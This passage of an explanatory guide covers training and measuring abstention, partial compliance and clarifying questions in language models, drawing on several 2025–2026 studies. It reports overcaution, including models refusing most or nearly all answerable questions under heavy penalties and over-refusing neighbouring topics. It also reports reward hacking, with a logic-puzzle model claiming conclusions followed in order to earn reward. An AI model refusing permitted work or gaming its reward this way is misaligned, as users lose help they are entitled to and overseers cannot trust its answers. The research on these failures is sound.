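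They also tested abstention, using school math problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly 70% of the time. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer received a penalty. At 70% accuracy, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 2.9, the trained model still answered 94% of the test problems. It abstained on 11% of those it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. With a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99% of the test problems, including every one it had originally solved in all eight attempts.

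In Jha and colleagues' reward sweep, abstention rose from 26% to 81%, so much smaller changes can also have large effects. A developer should therefore try several reward values in short runs before committing to a long run.

### A reward that depends on the question

Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by paying more for refusing hard questions than easy ones. They first trained a version of the agent without any reward for refusing and measured how often it answered each training question correctly. If that success rate is p, refusing the question earns

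1 − p^γ

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. (They count any p below 0.05 as 0.05.)

Suppose p is 0.2. Answering then earns 0.2 on average, while refusing earns 0.8 with γ = 1 but only about 0.28 with γ = 0.2. If p is 0.5 and γ is still 0.2, refusing earns about 0.13 and answering earns 0.5 on average, so answering is much better. At this γ, refusing earns more reward only on questions that the earlier agent got right less than about a quarter of the time.

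The reward for refusing also changes during training, falling when a batch contains more refusals than the success rates predict and rising when it contains fewer. If every response in a batch is a refusal, this reward approaches −1, which makes it hard for the model to keep refusing everything.

The table compares three versions of the fine-tuned agent, with results averaged over three sets of questions. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the sum of the other two columns.

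| Reward for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Varying, with γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Both rewards reduced wrong answers by about 16 percentage points. The fixed reward also reduced correct answers by 6.4 points, and the varying reward reduced them by 2.3. Accuracy on the questions the agent attempted rose from 55.9% without a reward for refusing to 66.2% with the varying reward. The advantage may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose γ = 0.2 after comparing six values on the same benchmarks.

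A reward that varies can still be wrong. With γ = 1 and no prior fine-tuning, the agent refused 36% of questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was 47.5%, lower than the 50.0% when refusing earned nothing.

*TIAR* (2026) proposes a similar reward that doesn't require an earlier version of the model. It estimates the success rate from the answers in the current group, and the reward for abstaining ranges from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

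### Counting what the model gained and lost

Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks do not mark which questions the agent should have refused. A developer who has such labels can be more precise. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 200 are unanswerable, and the trained model responds as follows:

| | Abstained | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable (200)** | 150 | 50 |
| **Answerable (800)** | 160 | 640 |

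Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, here 150/200, or 75%. Precision is the share of abstentions that were correct, here 150/310, or 48%, so more than half of the model's "I don't know" responses were to questions that had an answer.

Some of those 160 abstentions did no harm, because the model would have answered wrongly. If its accuracy on answerable questions is 70%, it gave up about 112 correct answers and avoided 48 wrong ones. It gave up fewer correct answers if it tends to abstain on harder questions. A developer can measure the loss directly by testing the model from before training on the same 160 questions.

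Precision also depends on how common unanswerable questions are, and test sets usually contain far more of them than ordinary use does. If only 20 in 1,000 real questions were unanswerable, the same model would abstain correctly on 15 and unnecessarily on 196, for a precision of 7%. The model's abstention rates, 75% on unanswerable questions and 20% on answerable ones, don't depend on that proportion, so they are safer to compare across tests.

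Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, report both rates for 27 models. The questions are about the video game Minecraft, and the unanswerable ones concern items added after the models' reference documents end. With documents to consult, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, the highest rate in the main comparison. But it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on them was 56.8%, almost the lowest. With extended reasoning turned on, its correct abstention fell to 73.7%, while attempts rose to 96.0% and accuracy to 69.7%. The second version would be more helpful to most users, but a ranking by abstention alone would put it lower.

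The classifier needs a strict definition of abstention. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, one model replied that no such item existed and that it would provide 0 points. The item was real but newer than the model's documents. Thakur and colleagues count this as an unsupported denial instead of an abstention. Other responses decline and then answer anyway. In the headmaster example, "I don't know, but it was probably Mr. Harris" should not count as abstention. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports such mixed responses in models trained to refuse when an image doesn't contain the answer, and warns that a refusal rate near 100% can hide them.

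### Partial compliance when the user's purpose changes

Partial compliance is harder to score because the right amount of help depends on the request. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that keeps the task the same and changes only the apparent purpose. Each of its 115 sets contains harmless, clearly malicious and ambiguous versions of a request, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. Another language model graded the responses of 20 models for helpfulness and harm.

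The average share of safe responses hid large differences. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 more often responded safely to all three versions of the same request. For example, two hypothetical models could each give 60 unsafe responses to 100 sets of three prompts. If the first model's unsafe responses all fall in the same 20 sets and the second's fall in 60 different sets, both models are safe on 80% of prompts, but the first responds safely to all three prompts in 80 sets and the second in only 40.

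The wording of a request also affected whether models responded safely. Across sets of five wordings of the same ambiguous request, a model on average responded safely to all five in 53% of sets, unsafely to all five in 21%, and safely to only some in the remaining 25%. A test with one wording per request would have counted many of these mixed cases as successes.

Uppaal and colleagues also sorted responses to the ambiguous requests by type. The grader judged 58% of high-level answers on the original topic unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it. Models may give vague answers mostly to the riskiest requests, so this doesn't prove that vagueness is dangerous. But a developer who assumes any answer without step-by-step instructions is safe will probably miss a lot of harm.

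The grader was least reliable on ambiguous requests. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its scores differed from human ratings by 0.78 points on average, while individual raters differed from one another by 0.56. People should therefore review a sample of these cases.

The same design works for requests that combine an acceptable part with a harmful one, though these differ from ambiguous requests. In the dog example, all three versions could ask for the complaint to the council. One would also ask for a treat to offer the dog with its owner's permission, another for "something to put in the dog's food", and the third for something to make the dog ill. The model should finish the letter in all three. It should help with the treat, ask about or narrow the second request, and openly decline the third. If it declines the additional request in every version, it has learned to react to mentions of dogs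 and food.

When a model fails, Uppaal and colleagues suggest showing it the request again and asking whether the right response is full help, limited help or a refusal. If it chooses full help, it has not recognized the risk and would need examples that teach it when each response is right. If it chooses limited help or a refusal, it recognized the risk but did not act on it, and would need more practice at carrying out the response. The second problem was more common for GPT-5.4.

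### Do clarifying questions help the user?

The obvious measures for clarifying questions are whether the model asks at the right time and whether its final answer improves. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a drawback that neither measure would show. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before recommending a plan. Each participant saw three plans, two of which broke one of the requirements listed on the screen.

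| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People were happier after answering questions, but they checked less and accepted more mistakes. They accepted 60% of the plans with a mistake in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether users wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited this preference but would arrive a week too late.

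The experiment held the number of faulty plans constant, whereas real clarifying questions should reduce it. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to prevent a quarter of the mistakes to keep the number of accepted mistakes the same. The participants also had nothing at stake. Because the plans reflected their answers, the study cannot separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a personalized plan. The results are still a good reason to measure errors in the final answer separately from user satisfaction, particularly if user ratings supply the training reward.

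Ambiguity is also an imperfect guide to when a question is needed. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure out of Minecraft blocks. When a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to two places, the builders almost never asked which one. They guessed, placed the blocks and sometimes followed up with "like that?" They asked questions more often when an instruction left out a color or a direction. Language models did the reverse, asking more about ambiguous phrases and less about missing details.

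People may have guessed because a misplaced block is easy to move. In at least one case, though, a wrong guess led to extra work that a model's question would have prevented. Madge and colleagues did not measure whether the questions were useful, and they prompted the models to ask whenever an instruction was unclear, so the comparison doesn't show whether people or models were better at asking. It does suggest that a test should consider how much harm a wrong guess would do. For example, "Which country?" is worth asking about a tax deadline because missing it is expensive, but a user who wants a birthday poem would probably prefer a draft to a question.

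### New prompts, later turns and later training

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can overstate success. The developer should hold out whole kinds of prompt, for example by training abstention on history and geography and testing it on medicine and sport. The prompts should also look like real requests. When Thakur and colleagues removed the short stories that introduced their questions, correct abstention rose for all ten models they tested, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average.

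Evaluators should also break results down by topic. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model trained to answer "No idea" about a few chosen subjects. It also refused 3.4% of questions about neighboring subjects, which it was supposed to answer. The rate was 0.5% for space missions but 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding refusal on questions that are hard for a model could have the same effect on a larger scale, making the model refuse more often when users ask about less documented cultures or in less common languages.

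Most of these tests cover a single reply, so they miss how the model behaves after the user responds. After "I don't know", a user may write "just give me your best guess." After the model has written the complaint and declined the rest, the user may ask again about the dog's food with a more innocent explanation. After the user answers a clarifying question, the model should use the answer and not ask another question out of habit. Extra steps can weaken a behavior even without pressure from the user. When Thakur and colleagues let models request more documents before answering, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of 40 configurations, by 10 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely improved.

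Later training can remove the behavior. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed the Tülu models, which are built on Llama 3.1, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Abstention on prompts with missing information dropped sharply during SFT. Abstention declined again during the final stage, which trained the model on math and on following precise instructions but never rewarded it for recognizing that a question had no answer. Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose solutions it once sampled, so a developer should repeat the full test after every stage, including stages that seem unrelated to the behavior.

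A well-established behavior can survive some change in the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a model logic puzzles in which it could earn a guaranteed reward by claiming that a conclusion followed, even when it didn't. When they trained the model this way from the start, its rate of honest verdicts on those puzzles fell to between 4% and 15%. They first trained another copy with a reward for verified answers only, and its rate stayed at or above 67% after they switched it to the weaker reward. The first stage had raised its success rate enough for honest answers to remain the better choice under the weaker reward. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a new behavior to survive a later judge that clearly prefers the old one.

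### When to go back a step

- **The behavior is still rare where it is needed.** Sample the policy again. If the behavior is missing, supply more examples of it. If it is present, test the judge.
- **Nearly every response shows the behavior.** Return to a checkpoint that still produced both kinds of response, and change the reward or the mixture of prompts before continuing.
- **The behavior is about as common where it is wrong as where it is right.** Check whether the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If it can, add prompts that call for the old behavior. If it can't, teach the distinction first.
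- **The behavior disappears when the wording or topic changes.** Write more varied demonstrations, and check whether the model has learned to rely on a hint or a phrase from the training prompts.
- **The response has the right form but the final answer is worse.** Judge whole conversations or finished tasks instead of single replies.
- **A later training stage removes the behavior.** Put good examples in front of that stage's judge, and include prompts that need the behavior in its training data.
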